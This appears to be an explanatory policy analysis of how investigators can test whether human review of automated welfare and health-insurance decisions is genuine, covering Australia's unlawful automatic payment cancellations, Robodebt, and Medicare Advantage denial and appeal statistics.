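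Officials were involved in all 964 people's cases and may have been conscientious. If an official spent 40 minutes on the phone with someone, read the whole file and rejected a poor excuse for good reasons, the handle time would look excellent and the access log would show that the official had opened the file. The records would also show officials accepting some excuses and rejecting others. None of this would reveal that nobody had considered whether to cancel the payment. Investigators have to know what the law requires a reviewer to decide before they can tell whether the reviewer decided it.

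An official who thought the penalty too harsh could perhaps have accepted a claimant's weak excuse, much as Polish caseworkers chose questionnaire answers with a profile in mind. The Ombudsman's count would not include these claimants, because they kept their payments.

The agencies believed that the amendment only gave better legal support to what they already did, and the explanatory memorandum reflected this. The Ombudsman answered that parliament had enacted a broad discretion, whatever DEWR had intended. The problem was that neither a person nor a program had exercised that discretion. Automation was not unlawful in itself. Australian social security law lets computer programs make decisions on behalf of the head of DEWR, and the Ombudsman's own guidance acknowledges that the courts haven't settled whether a person must exercise every discretion.

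### Why the quality checks found nothing

Emails and written answers that the Ombudsman obtained from both agencies show how they missed the change. DEWR's policy staff assumed that its lawyers knew the cancellations were automatic. The lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood the amendment, which they later said was "never designed to support automation".

In April 2021, while the bill was still a draft, Services Australia asked DEWR for more detail about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. The agencies met four days later. DEWR then wrote that the bill was supposed to support existing processes, not change them, and Services Australia raised no further concerns. Services Australia could not give the Ombudsman any record of how it had considered the effect on automatic cancellations.

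A missing record like this often weakens the claimant's case in a lawsuit, but an ombudsman can report that the agency has no evidence that it considered the question.

Both agencies had quality checks, but these were based on the same mistake as the original decisions. DEWR tested new software releases against its business rules. If a rule requires cancellation whenever there is no excuse, a program that does this passes the test. Services Australia checked whether its decisions had a basis in legislation, but it believed that automatic cancellation had one. Its team for investigating serious harm to customers looked for signs such as poor administration, and a cancellation that followed the usual procedure would have shown none.

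More checking of the same kind would not have helped. If Services Australia had re-examined 500 cancellations and agreed with the official about the excuse every time, it would have reported no errors, even though all 500 were unlawful.

The consultancy Deloitte compared DEWR's computer system with the law in a review for the department. In June 2025 it found that the system's logic did not match the framework's policy and legislative intent, and it could give no assurance that the system's decisions were appropriate. DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025) notes that Deloitte did not examine human decision-making or the systems at Services Australia, so the review provides little evidence of how carefully officials considered people's excuses.

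### Who discovered the error

The Ombudsman's investigation explained the error but did not discover it. Outside lawyers noticed it while advising DEWR on something else.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2022 | The new law takes effect, and automatic cancellations continue |
| September 2023 | Outside lawyers raise the problem with DEWR |
| March 2024 | DEWR receives draft legal advice |
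| 4 July 2024 | DEWR pauses the cancellations without telling the public |
| 27 November 2024 | DEWR staff brief the Ombudsman |
| 28 November 2024 | DEWR mentions possible incorrect cancellations in a release of quarterly data |
| 6 December 2024 | The Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS) complains to the Ombudsman |
| 4 February 2025 | The Ombudsman announces an investigation |

ACOSS, which represents community welfare groups, complained nine days after DEWR had briefed the Ombudsman. ACOSS was reacting to the news that about 1,000 cancellations might have been illegal. ACOSS (2025) nevertheless said that the Ombudsman was responding to its complaint, which probably did add pressure. Advocates and reporters had also been drawing attention to other faults in the system for months.

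DEWR took almost six weeks to ask formally for legal advice and almost ten months to stop the cancellations. The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped them at the first warning, but thought the department had enough information to act once it received the draft advice in March. By waiting, the department left job seekers to bear the risk that the cancellations were unlawful. Cancellations averaged about 36 a month over the whole period. At that rate, DEWR cancelled about 360 payments after the first warning, including more than 100 after the draft advice.

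DEWR waited nearly five months after the pause before telling the Ombudsman. Even an investigator with strong powers to demand documents has to know there is something to ask about, and until November 2024 the Ombudsman relied largely on DEWR for that knowledge.

### What the interviews showed

In December 2025 a second report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, examined the human decisions that led up to the cancellations. Outsourced employment agencies record the demerits. When someone has enough demerits, a Services Australia official assesses whether the person can realistically meet the agency's requirements.

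The Ombudsman's staff observed some of Services Australia's interviews. They found that the agencies' notes were often minimal and generic, so the outcome depended most on how well people could explain their circumstances to an official they had never dealt with.

Services Australia carried out 3,820 of these assessments between July and September 2024, and decided that 51% of the people could not meet their requirements. In about 60% of those cases, the main reason was something the person had newly disclosed. Nearly 1,200 people therefore avoided the Penalty Zone largely because of a fact that was not on file, or at least not where the official could find it.

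This is good evidence of real review, because officials often departed from the agency's view for reasons specific to the person. It also shows that the review was fragile, because it depended on what people disclosed. Someone too ashamed to tell a stranger about a mental illness could get the same official and the same questions and still end up in the Penalty Zone.

The investigators watched only four recordings of the later interviews, in which officials decide whether someone had a reasonable excuse. In one, the official imposed a penalty without telling the person that they could ask for a review, but four recordings can't show how common that was. The template cancellation letter is better evidence of usual practice because Services Australia used it as a standard text. It said that the person did not have a reasonable excuse without explaining why, and it mentioned the right to a review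 in small print. Nobody could have learned from it that an official had skipped a legally required decision.

First Nations people made up 46% of those who unlawfully lost their payments, but on average only 16% of those using the employment service. Earlier decisions about demerits may partly explain this gap, so it doesn't measure the effect of the missing step alone. Almost a quarter of the people affected had a recorded vulnerability, such as homelessness, a mental illness or poor literacy. The new discretion would have let an official weigh these circumstances before cutting off someone's income.

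DEWR's compensation process gives a rough idea of how much the missing decision mattered. The department chose to repay only people who would have kept their payments if an official had applied the discretion lawfully. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended compensation in 651 cases, equivalent to about two-thirds of the 964 people. That figure could be too high, since staff knew the department was at fault and may have been generous, or too low, since they may have turned people down because the old files contained so little about their lives.

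The recommended payments averaged about $1,440, close to four weeks of the basic benefit. The Ombudsman considered the approach unfair because people who had also borrowed money or paid late fees had to make a separate claim, often with evidence from three years earlier. DEWR's first letter to them did not give the date of the unlawful cancellation.

### What the government has changed

An ombudsman can usually only recommend changes. The Commonwealth Ombudsman can take an unresolved matter to the prime minister and parliament, but can't order an agency to rewrite its software or pay anyone. DEWR accepted the recommendations addressed to it in both reports, so their effect should be judged by what it has done since.

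DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) promised that human decision-makers would consider a person's circumstances before reducing or cancelling a payment for failing to meet their obligations. The government set aside $44 million, largely for these decision-makers, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026).

Adding a real human decision to the automated process has taken far longer than changing one word in the law, and the new process is still not ready. Simon Duggan (2026), who now heads DEWR, said in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that the power DEWR had used to cancel the 964 people's payments would stay paused until safeguards were in place, probably in the first quarter of 2027. He told a Senate committee that the work included training the human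 decision-makers, as Garbutt-Young reported in *System that cancelled welfare payments taken offline*.

Other penalties have already returned. On 26 October 2026, DEWR resumed cancelling the payments of people who fail to reconnect with employment services within four weeks, and suspending payments to people who refuse suitable work. Duggan had said the restart would depend on system testing, better guidance for decision-makers and additional safeguards. But he listed these powers separately from those awaiting "enhanced human decision making", and the government has promised to ensure that officials apply discretion "where required by law". That wording could allow automatic cancellation where the law doesn't require a person to decide.

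The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return*, claims that the resumed cancellations happen "without human oversight". If so, their effect could be much larger than that of the original error. In *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, a joint statement with other advocacy groups, the Antipoverty Centre (2026) said that the agencies had cancelled more than 80,000 payments under these rules in one year before the pause. One of the groups, Economic Justice Australia, estimates that about 310,000 people lost payments illegally. The Commonwealth Ombudsman acknowledged concerns about the reconnection rule but investigated a different power, so the finding about 964 people neither confirms nor refutes that estimate.

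The government has partly changed its approach to compensation. Since October 2026, DEWR has been inviting people in batches to claim compensation for non-financial losses as well as money they would have received. The Ombudsman had called on the department to consider both.

DEWR has been slow to act even when required to by statute. The 2022 law also required it to establish a Digital Protections Framework, rules to keep automated employment services fair and transparent. The department consulted the public on a draft in September 2026, more than four years later, and has yet to adopt it.

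### Robodebt and a misled Ombudsman

The Commonwealth Ombudsman had investigated an automated welfare system before, with a much worse result. That system, popularly known as Robodebt, reclaimed supposed overpayments from people who had received benefits. The Department of Human Services, later Services Australia, compared the income these people had reported with tax records.

Before the scheme, this comparison turned up about 300,000 discrepancies a year. Staff investigated the roughly 20,000 with the highest risk, and could use legal powers to get pay records from employers. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) reports that the department planned about 783,000 checks for 2016–17, almost 40 times the number staff had been investigating. To make this possible, the department used software to send the letters and calculate the debts, and stopped asking employers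 for records. People had to find their own old payslips, and if they didn't respond or left gaps, the system filled in the missing income with an average.

Averaging a year's income across fortnights can make someone appear to owe a debt they don't owe. Suppose a casual worker stays on one employer's books for a year and earns $26,000. They earn $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, when they claim benefits and truthfully report no income. The average is $1,000 a fortnight, so the worker seems to have hidden $13,000 while on benefits. An officer with the payslips would see at once that the worker earned nothing in those fortnights.

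Human involvement alone would not have prevented this. For a year from July 2015, before the online system was ready, staff investigated 100,000 discrepancies by manually applying the approach the software would later use. That approach no longer required them to get the records that would have shown whether a debt was real.

Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, investigated after receiving many complaints. His office visited the department, took briefings from its staff and read key documents. He found unclear letters, poor staff training and a system that was hard to use, and recommended improvements. But he was satisfied that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department when it made the decision. That was weak reassurance because the scheme had changed what information the department collected.

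Glenn also noted that about 20% of people whom the department contacted owed nothing, about the same share as under the manual process. This similarity offered limited reassurance, because the old process had concentrated on the riskiest cases while the new one was meant to cover all of them, so a careful investigation might well have cleared a larger share. The software could also raise a debt against someone who never replied.

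In the report, the Ombudsman thanked the Department of Human Services for its cooperation and did not settle whether the scheme was lawful. In a follow-up, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) found "significant progress" on the earlier recommendations as a whole. The department had made the system easier to use, but the scheme still had no proper legal basis.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, published its findings in July 2023. It found "dishonesty and collusion" to keep the scheme's legal problem from coming to light (reprinted in Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023). The commission also listed the Ombudsman's office among the institutions that had failed to hinder the scheme.

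The robodebt royal commission faulted the Commonwealth Ombudsman's investigation as well as dishonest officials. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* quotes its finding that Richard Glenn, then acting ombudsman, took none of the steps available to him to resolve whether the scheme was legal, and left draft text on the question out of his report. The commission concluded that the investigation had done "more harm than good" because the scheme's supporters could use it to deflect criticism.

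*Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026), from Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), later found that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's office during the 2017 investigation. Kate Chaney's *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026) identifies Wilson as a former deputy secretary of the Department of Social Services. Glenn had thanked a different department, Human Services, and the finding about Wilson is not evidence that everyone there was uncooperative. The case shows that an investigator can receive briefings and documents from one department while someone in another gives a false account of the central issue.

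The NACC did not refer Wilson to prosecutors. It said there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, and that a criminal court could not use key admissions from its investigation. Its finding came nine years after the Ombudsman's report, too late to help people who had received debt notices in the meantime.

### A Senate subcommittee and the insurers

Ombudsmen who oversee government agencies generally have no power over private health insurers, but the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations can demand records from companies as well as public bodies. After STAT and others reported on insurers' use of predictive software, the subcommittee investigated how the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers handled requests for post-acute care. It published a staff report in October 2024.

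Two of its members, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, summarised that work in a July 2026 letter to UnitedHealthcare (Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2026). Staff had reviewed more than 280,000 pages, including internal emails, strategy documents and prior authorization data that regulators had not received before. The documents indicated that insurers looked for ways to refuse a growing share of this expensive care.

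Every insurer said that human reviewers had to make all final denials, but the subcommittee described ways employees "may have been pressured" to follow machine-generated recommendations. Both can be true, as the evidence about nH Predict also suggests.

The wording is cautious, and "employees" could mean coordinators as well as the doctors who issue denials. Like naviHealth's targets, evidence of pressure doesn't show what a doctor did with a particular patient's file.

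The subcommittee also found that contractors may have had more flexibility than the insurers' own employees when using predictive tools. An insurer could enforce a strict policy on its own staff while sending many of its cases to a contractor with looser rules. An investigator who hears that "our doctors review every denial" should therefore ask whether this includes denials by contractors.

Anyone can read the subcommittee's report, unlike most documents from court discovery. But its staff chose which documents to describe, and outsiders can't easily check whether the others support the same conclusion. The evidence covered 2018 to 2022, so even when the report appeared, it could not show whether the insurers had since changed their practices.

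The July 2026 letter was partly an attempt to find out. Two new reports on denials by government inspectors had renewed the senators' concern, and they asked UnitedHealthcare for records from January 2023 onwards. Some of their questions could help to test human review:

- How many employees and contractors evaluate requests for post-acute care, and how many of them are doctors?
- How many requests does the company initially deny each year?
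- How often does it deny care again after a patient wins an appeal, and how soon does it send another notice ending coverage?
- Which policies does it have to stop predictive software from unduly influencing clinicians?

The first two answers would make it possible to calculate a rough upper limit on the average time per denial, as with Cigna's doctors.

The question about repeat denials concerns an allegation in the lawsuit against UnitedHealth. If a new denial typically followed within two or three days of a successful appeal, the company would have to explain what had changed about so many patients so quickly. It might have good explanations in individual cases, but a consistent pattern would be hard to reconcile with a fresh judgement each time.

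The senators requested all records about the process, which might include an override rate, but they did not ask directly how many of the software's recommendations the doctors had rejected each year. That question would have been harder to sidestep than a broad request, which a company can answer with thousands of pages of policies.

The senators also had less power to enforce their request than the subcommittee had in 2024, when Blumenthal chaired it. By July 2026 Blumenthal was the subcommittee's senior minority member, and the new chair, Ron Johnson, received a copy of the letter but did not sign it. A subpoena generally needs the support of the chair or a majority of members. The senators gave UnitedHealthcare two weeks to reply but could not compel a reply on their own.

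## Audits of outcomes: appeals, denial rates and re-examined cases

In June 2026, the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) published the two reports that prompted the senators' letter. They covered requests for post-acute care that 19 Medicare Advantage insurers had handled two years earlier. The inspectors worked from the outcomes of those requests, so they did not need to see a review screen or question a doctor.

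The three main ways to audit outcomes are to count how many appeals succeed, compare denial rates across organisations, and ask experts to decide a sample of cases again. Each method gives some evidence of whether the decisions were right, but much less of whether anyone seriously considered them.

### When nearly every appeal succeeds

HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examines requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy. In June 2024 the insurers denied 12% of these requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. For every 1,000 requests, the insurers denied about 120 and reversed about 21 of those denials on appeal.

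UnitedHealthcare received 42% of the appeals and reversed the denial in 99.7% of them. Healthcare Dive reported that this largely drove the high overall reversal rate, but even the other insurers must have reversed about 92% of their appealed denials for the average to reach 95%.

HHS OIG counted appeals from 2014 to 2016 and was already warning that the high number of reversals might mean people were not getting care they were owed.

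An insurer may reverse a denial on appeal even though the first reviewer was right on the evidence available. Suppose a hospital requests a nursing home place but forgets to attach the therapist's notes. A doctor reads the whole file, finds nothing to show that the patient needs daily therapy, and refuses. The hospital appeals with the notes attached, and a second doctor approves the request. The decision was reversed even though both doctors weighed the case. Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that AHIP, the insurers' trade association, said HHS OIG had ignored missing documents and other administrative reasons for denials.

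Missing documents probably explain some of the reversals, but they are unlikely to explain a reversal rate of 99.7%. Nearly everyone who appealed would have had to qualify for the care and find the right document. Honest disagreement between doctors is also an unlikely explanation, because if most of the appeals were borderline cases, the second doctor should have sided with the first fairly often.

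The health policy organisation KFF offers a less flattering explanation for the high reversal rate in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). If an insurer upholds its denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and a loss there hurts the plan's official quality rating. An insurer that expects few appeals might therefore prefer to grant them all. In that case the appeal could be as nominal as the original review, with staff approving every appealed request without reading it. A 99.7% reversal rate is at least as consistent with that practice as with careful reconsideration.

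Auditors could test whether missing documents explain the reversals by comparing the file on the day of the denial with the file on the day of the reversal. If the insurer reversed 300 denials and the hospital had added nothing to the file in 250 of them, missing documents could explain at most 50. The other 250 would be good evidence that the first reviewers had applied the wrong standard or overlooked something, though auditors would still need an access log to tell which.

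### The denials nobody appealed

Reversal rates on appeal are also subject to a selection effect, because the denials that patients appeal may differ from those they don't. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, patients appeal 50, and the insurer reverses 40, a reversal rate of 80%. These appeals show only that, if every patient had appealed, the insurer would have reversed between 4% of the denials (the same 40) and 99% (those 40 plus the 950 that weren't appealed).

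In general, if *a* is the share of denials appealed and *r* is the reversal rate:

*a × r ≤ reversal rate if everyone appealed ≤ 1 − a × (1 − r)*

The lower limit counts only actual reversals. The upper limit assumes that every denial would have been reversed except those the insurer upheld. The table gives both limits for HHS OIG's figures for June 2024 and for the figures for all services in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), which also count partial reversals.

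| Type of denial | Share appealed | Reversal rate | Possible rate if everyone had appealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 13% to 82% |
| Long-term care hospital | 36% | 36% | 13% to 77% |
| All Medicare Advantage services | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% to 98% |
| All services, Kaiser plans only | 1.6% | 51.0% | 1% to 99% |

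The reversal rate for nursing facilities is more than twice the rate for long-term care hospitals, but the lower limits are only four percentage points apart. Far more people appealed the hospital denials, so a lower success rate still produced a similar number of proven reversals. Kaiser patients appealed fewer than one denial in 60, so the appeals provide almost no evidence about the rest.

Unappealed denials could be better or worse founded than appealed ones. Hospitals know the coverage rules and may fight only the cases they expect to win, which would push the reversal rate above the share of all denials that were wrong. But the patients least able to appeal may include some with the strongest claims, such as a confused 88-year-old with no family nearby. The wait also deters people. According to LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, appeals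 over nursing facility care took six days on average, and 17% took ten days or more, usually while the patient was in a hospital bed. LeadingAge represents providers of care for older people and had asked for the investigation.

Insurers also care how many denials go unappealed. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. Even if all those appeals had succeeded, they would have proved just 5% of the denials wrong.

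Re-examining a random sample of unappealed denials would greatly narrow the range of possible error rates. For nursing facilities, 820 of every 1,000 denials went unappealed. If experts re-examined 200 of those, chosen at random, and found that the insurer should have approved 50, that rate would imply 205 wrongful denials among the 820. Adding the 171 denials reversed on appeal gives 376, or about 38% of all denials. Allowing for sampling error, the true figure would probably lie between 33% and 43%, compared with a range of 17% to 99% without the sample.

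### Testing the "90% error rate"

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleges that 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed. Suppose that is accurate, and that patients appealed 18% of denials, as they did for nursing facilities in June 2024. If every denial had been appealed, anywhere from 16% to 98% could have been reversed.

Even the upper end would not be an error rate for nH Predict. An error rate would have to cover everyone the software made predictions for, including people whose care the company approved. It would also need a definition of an error, since a prediction of 17 days is much further off for a patient who needed 60 days than for one who needed 19.

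A medical director also stands between nH Predict's prediction and the denial. If UnitedHealth is right that these doctors ignore the software, a reversal shows only that a doctor was wrong. If the patients are right that the doctors deferred to it, a reversal is evidence against both the doctor and the software. The reversal rate is the same in either case, so it can't show who made the decision.

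In the new federal figures, insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's nursing facility denials when patients appealed. That rate leaves out the 86% of requests that naviHealth approved and the denials that patients didn't appeal, which were probably the majority, as they were for denials generally. LeadingAge nevertheless took it as a measure of how often naviHealth's "algorithm or AI tools get the decision wrong".

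naviHealth says it stopped running nH Predict reports for these admission requests in May 2023, more than a year before June 2024, the month HHS OIG studied. If that is true, the reports did not produce the denials in OIG's data.

UnitedHealthcare's own denial rate for nursing facilities offers a rough test of the software's influence at this stage. The rate was 12.6% in 2022 and 12.9% in June 2024, according to the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The senators presented this as a rise, but a difference of 0.3 percentage points between a full year and a single month could easily be chance. Still, the rate did not fall after naviHealth stopped running the reports. Perhaps the reports had never mattered much to admission decisions, reviewers had grown used to refusing at that rate, or another tool had taken over. The figures are weak evidence for any of these explanations because they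 include requests that naviHealth didn't handle, but they do count against the simplest account, that the reports caused the denials and removing them would have stopped the problem.

### Comparing one insurer with another

A comparison of denial rates avoids the selection effect in appeals because it covers every request. The second June 2026 report, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, found that the biggest insurers refused the most expensive kinds of post-acute care more often than most of their rivals. Snowbeck (2026), in *Report finds high denial rates at UnitedHealth, two other Medicare Advantage plans*, gave the rates:

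| Insurer | Inpatient rehabilitation requests denied | Long-term care hospital requests denied |
|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth | 66% | 71% |
| Humana | 54% | 72% |
| CVS Health | 51% | 80% |
| 16 smaller insurers combined | 41% | 42% |

UnitedHealth denied 250 more of every 1,000 rehabilitation requests than the smaller insurers did. That gap needs an explanation, but HHS OIG said it could not tell from its data whether the denials were inappropriate. There is no single correct denial rate, and the smaller insurers could be approving too much care.

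AHIP's spokesperson made this argument, citing an earlier HHS OIG study that estimated that traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, had paid rehabilitation facilities $5.7 billion in 2013 for care that was not reasonable and necessary. An insurer that catches such cases should have a high denial rate. But the study covered a different programme more than a decade ago, so it can't show that UnitedHealth's extra denials were for unnecessary stays.

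Patient mix is another possible explanation. In the nursing facility report, insurers refused 40% of requests for people who already lived in a nursing home and 11% for everyone else. Some insurers said that residents could get part-time nursing or therapy there, or that severe cognitive problems would keep them from benefiting from daily therapy. Two insurers that both applied those rates could still have different overall denial rates. If residents made up 3% of requests at one and 30% at the other, the first would deny 12% of all requests and the second 20%.

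Actual denial rates for nursing facilities ranged from 0.4% to 23%. The number of nursing home residents can't account for that whole range, because an insurer with no residents would still deny 11%. Other differences between patients, or in what hospitals request, might explain more of it. To find out, auditors would have to compare people with similar diagnoses and needs. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, does not routinely collect data on individual requests, and HHS OIG has recommended that it start. CMS neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation, which remains open, with an update due on 7 December 2026.

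Denial rates based on few requests can also mislead. Highmark Health denied 73% of requests for long-term care hospitals, a higher rate than UnitedHealth's, but it received only 63 such requests, according to TechTarget's *Top Medicare Advantage plans deny up to 80% of rehab requests*. Approving five more would have lowered its rate to 65%.

Insurers can rank very differently depending on whether denials are counted per request or per member. Across all services in 2024, UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests, Humana 5.8% and Elevance 4.2%. KFF also reported that they received 1.0, 2.2 and 3.0 requests per member, respectively, which works out to about 13 denials per 100 members at all three companies. UnitedHealth requires approval for fewer services, and an insurer that stops checking routine requests will see its denial rate rise even if it refuses no more care. Similarly, traditional Medicare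 denied 22.9% of requests that year, three times the Medicare Advantage rate, because it requires approval only for a short list of services, many of them prone to overuse.

The rehabilitation figures are less open to this objection because they compare one kind of care, but urgency can still matter. Advisory Board (2026) reported that six Medicare Advantage insurers denied 5% to 17% of standard requests and 3% to 13% of expedited ones.

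Differences in coverage rules may matter most when judging human review by denial rates. HHS OIG suggested that very high or very low rates might reflect how insurers interpret Medicare's criteria. If a company requires evidence that a patient can manage three hours of therapy a day from the first day, doctors who read every file carefully will deny many requests, while a company with a looser rule and doctors who approve everything unread will have a low denial rate and no complaints. Since 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to follow the same coverage criteria as traditional Medicare, which limits how much their rules can legitimately differ, but the criteria still leave room for interpretation.

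naviHealth handled half of all nursing facility requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% when insurers decided themselves and 9% for other contractors. These averages mix many insurers and types of patient. Comparing reviewers who work for the same insurer would remove some of these differences. If one insurer randomly divided similar requests between naviHealth and its own staff, a persistent gap in denial rates would show that the outcome depended on who handled the request, but not which group was reading the files.

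Reversal rates are also hard to compare. Among the 19 insurers, the reversal rate for rehabilitation denials ranged from 14% to 86%. The insurer at 14% may have made excellent initial decisions, or it may have been reluctant to overturn its own denials, since the same company decides both the request and the first appeal.

### Deciding a random sample again

The most informative audits have independent experts re-examine a random sample of decided cases. Random sampling avoids selection bias, and the experts have no stake in defending the original decisions. HHS OIG took this approach in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), which remains the benchmark for Medicare Advantage.

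The inspectors took a stratified random sample of 250 prior authorization denials and 250 refusals to pay for care already given, all issued by 15 of the largest insurers in the first week of June 2019. This method divides the cases into groups and draws at random from each. According to Policy & Medicine, coding experts reviewed every case file, and physicians examined the medical records in a subset, to determine whether each request met Medicare's coverage rules.

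The experts faulted 33 of 247 prior authorization denials, or about 13%, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022). They faulted 18% of the payment refusals, according to APTA (2022), the physical therapists' professional association. A simple random sample of 247 would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the true share for prior authorization was probably between 9% and 18%.

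AHIP called the report misleading because insurers had approved 95% of requests in 2018. Both figures can be true. If insurers refuse 5% of requests and 13% of those refusals are wrong, they wrongly refuse 65 requests in every 10,000. That is a small share, but at the current volume of nearly 53 million requests a year it would come to more than 340,000 wrongful refusals.

This sample also shows that the reversal rate on appeal can greatly overstate the error rate. In 2019, the year the sample covers, insurers reversed more than 80% of the denials that patients appealed, by KFF's count. That is about six times the error rate HHS OIG found. Some of the difference arises because appealed denials are not a random sample of all denials, and some because appeals can include new evidence.

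Mistakes also stayed hidden because few patients appealed. Patients appealed 7.5% of denials in 2019, which works out to 75 appeals and about 60 reversals for every 1,000 denials. If 130 of those 1,000 denials were wrong, at least 70 wrong denials were never reversed. The number would be higher if some of the 60 reversals happened only because patients submitted new information.

The 13% figure is seven years old and covers every kind of service, so it can't be applied to nursing facilities in 2024, where the denials may have been much worse.

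### What the mistakes reveal about the reviewer

The reasons for wrong denials are more useful than their number for testing human review. Connole (2026), in *95% of SNF Denials of Care by MA Plans Overturned, Says OIG*, lists the common reasons from the 2022 report. Insurers applied clinical criteria that are not in Medicare's rules, said requests lacked documentation when they had enough, and made processing errors, some by people and some by computer systems.

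A wrong denial caused by a faulty rule is hardly evidence of nominal review. A doctor told to require an X-ray before approving a scan may study the file closely, see that there is no X-ray and refuse the scan. Closer reading would only make the doctor apply the rule more consistently.

A denial that cites missing documents is much more revealing if the documents were already in the file, but auditors need to check the exact wording of the letter. "No therapy notes received" is false if the notes arrived two days before the denial, whereas "The notes do not establish a need for daily therapy" may be a poor judgement by someone who read them.

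A processing error could come from a reviewer overlooking a page or from a system set up to reject a valid code before any reviewer sees the request. Auditors could distinguish the two by recording the cause of each wrong denial, who had opened the file and for how long.

Expert panels may go looking for faults if they know that every case is a denial. Panel members may also disagree with each other. If two experts deciding the same files differ on one case in ten, an error rate of 13% could consist largely of cases on which competent people disagree. Auditors can measure this disagreement by having two experts decide each case separately, and can hide the original outcomes by mixing in approvals. The approvals would also let them check whether the insurer wrongly approved some cases as well as wrongly denying others.

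HHS OIG plans to examine a sample of case files to see how insurers review requests for post-acute care. This could go further than the 2022 study if the inspectors look at reviewers' notes and access logs as well as the decisions. CMS is also testing more detailed data collection this year and expects to require it from 2027, though KFF warned that the results would take several years to appear.

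Insurers can commission their own audits, but they also choose what those audits examine. In November 2026 UnitedHealth released a review of how UnitedHealthcare develops its medical policies, which found minor problems. Pifer Parduhn (2026) pointed out in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* that the review did not evaluate how staff apply those policies. A review of policies alone cannot show whether an insurer's doctors open the files of the cases they decide.

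### Decisions made with and without staff

Some agencies let software decide certain cases alone and involve staff in others. Michigan's unemployment agency did this with MiDAS, a system that accused people of benefit fraud. If re-examination finds fewer mistakes in the cases where staff took part, that would not necessarily mean the staff prevented them.

The two groups may have differed from the start. Software might decide a case alone when someone doesn't answer a letter, and pass it to an employee when a reply arrives. People who never received the letter would then be concentrated in the computer-only group. Or the agency might give staff the cases with the best evidence, such as pay records from an employer. Either way, the staff's cases could contain fewer mistakes even if no employee read them.

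It is hard to tell from error rates whether staff removed false accusations or simply received stronger cases. In an invented example, 60% of an agency's computer-only accusations turn out to be wrong, but only 30% of those with staff involvement. The staff may have received 1,000 cases of the same quality as the computer-only ones, 600 of them false, and dropped about 430 of the false ones. That would leave 570 accusations, of which 170, or 30%, were wrong. Or they may have received 1,000 stronger cases, 300 of them false, and approved every one, which also gives an error rate of 30%.

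Investigators could tell the two versions apart by counting the cases that staff dropped, which number 430 in the first and none in the second. An audit that samples only the accusations people received will miss these cases, so investigators have to ask for the whole queue. Randomly assigning similar cases to software alone or to software with staff would be a cleaner test, but few agencies would agree to an experiment in which people are accused of fraud without a human check.

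Investigators also need to know what "staff involvement" meant. An error would count as involving staff if an employee only typed in an address, or if an employee spent an hour on the accusation but had only the software's wrong income figures to work from. Such errors show that the human step failed to catch a mistake, but they don't show that no review took place.
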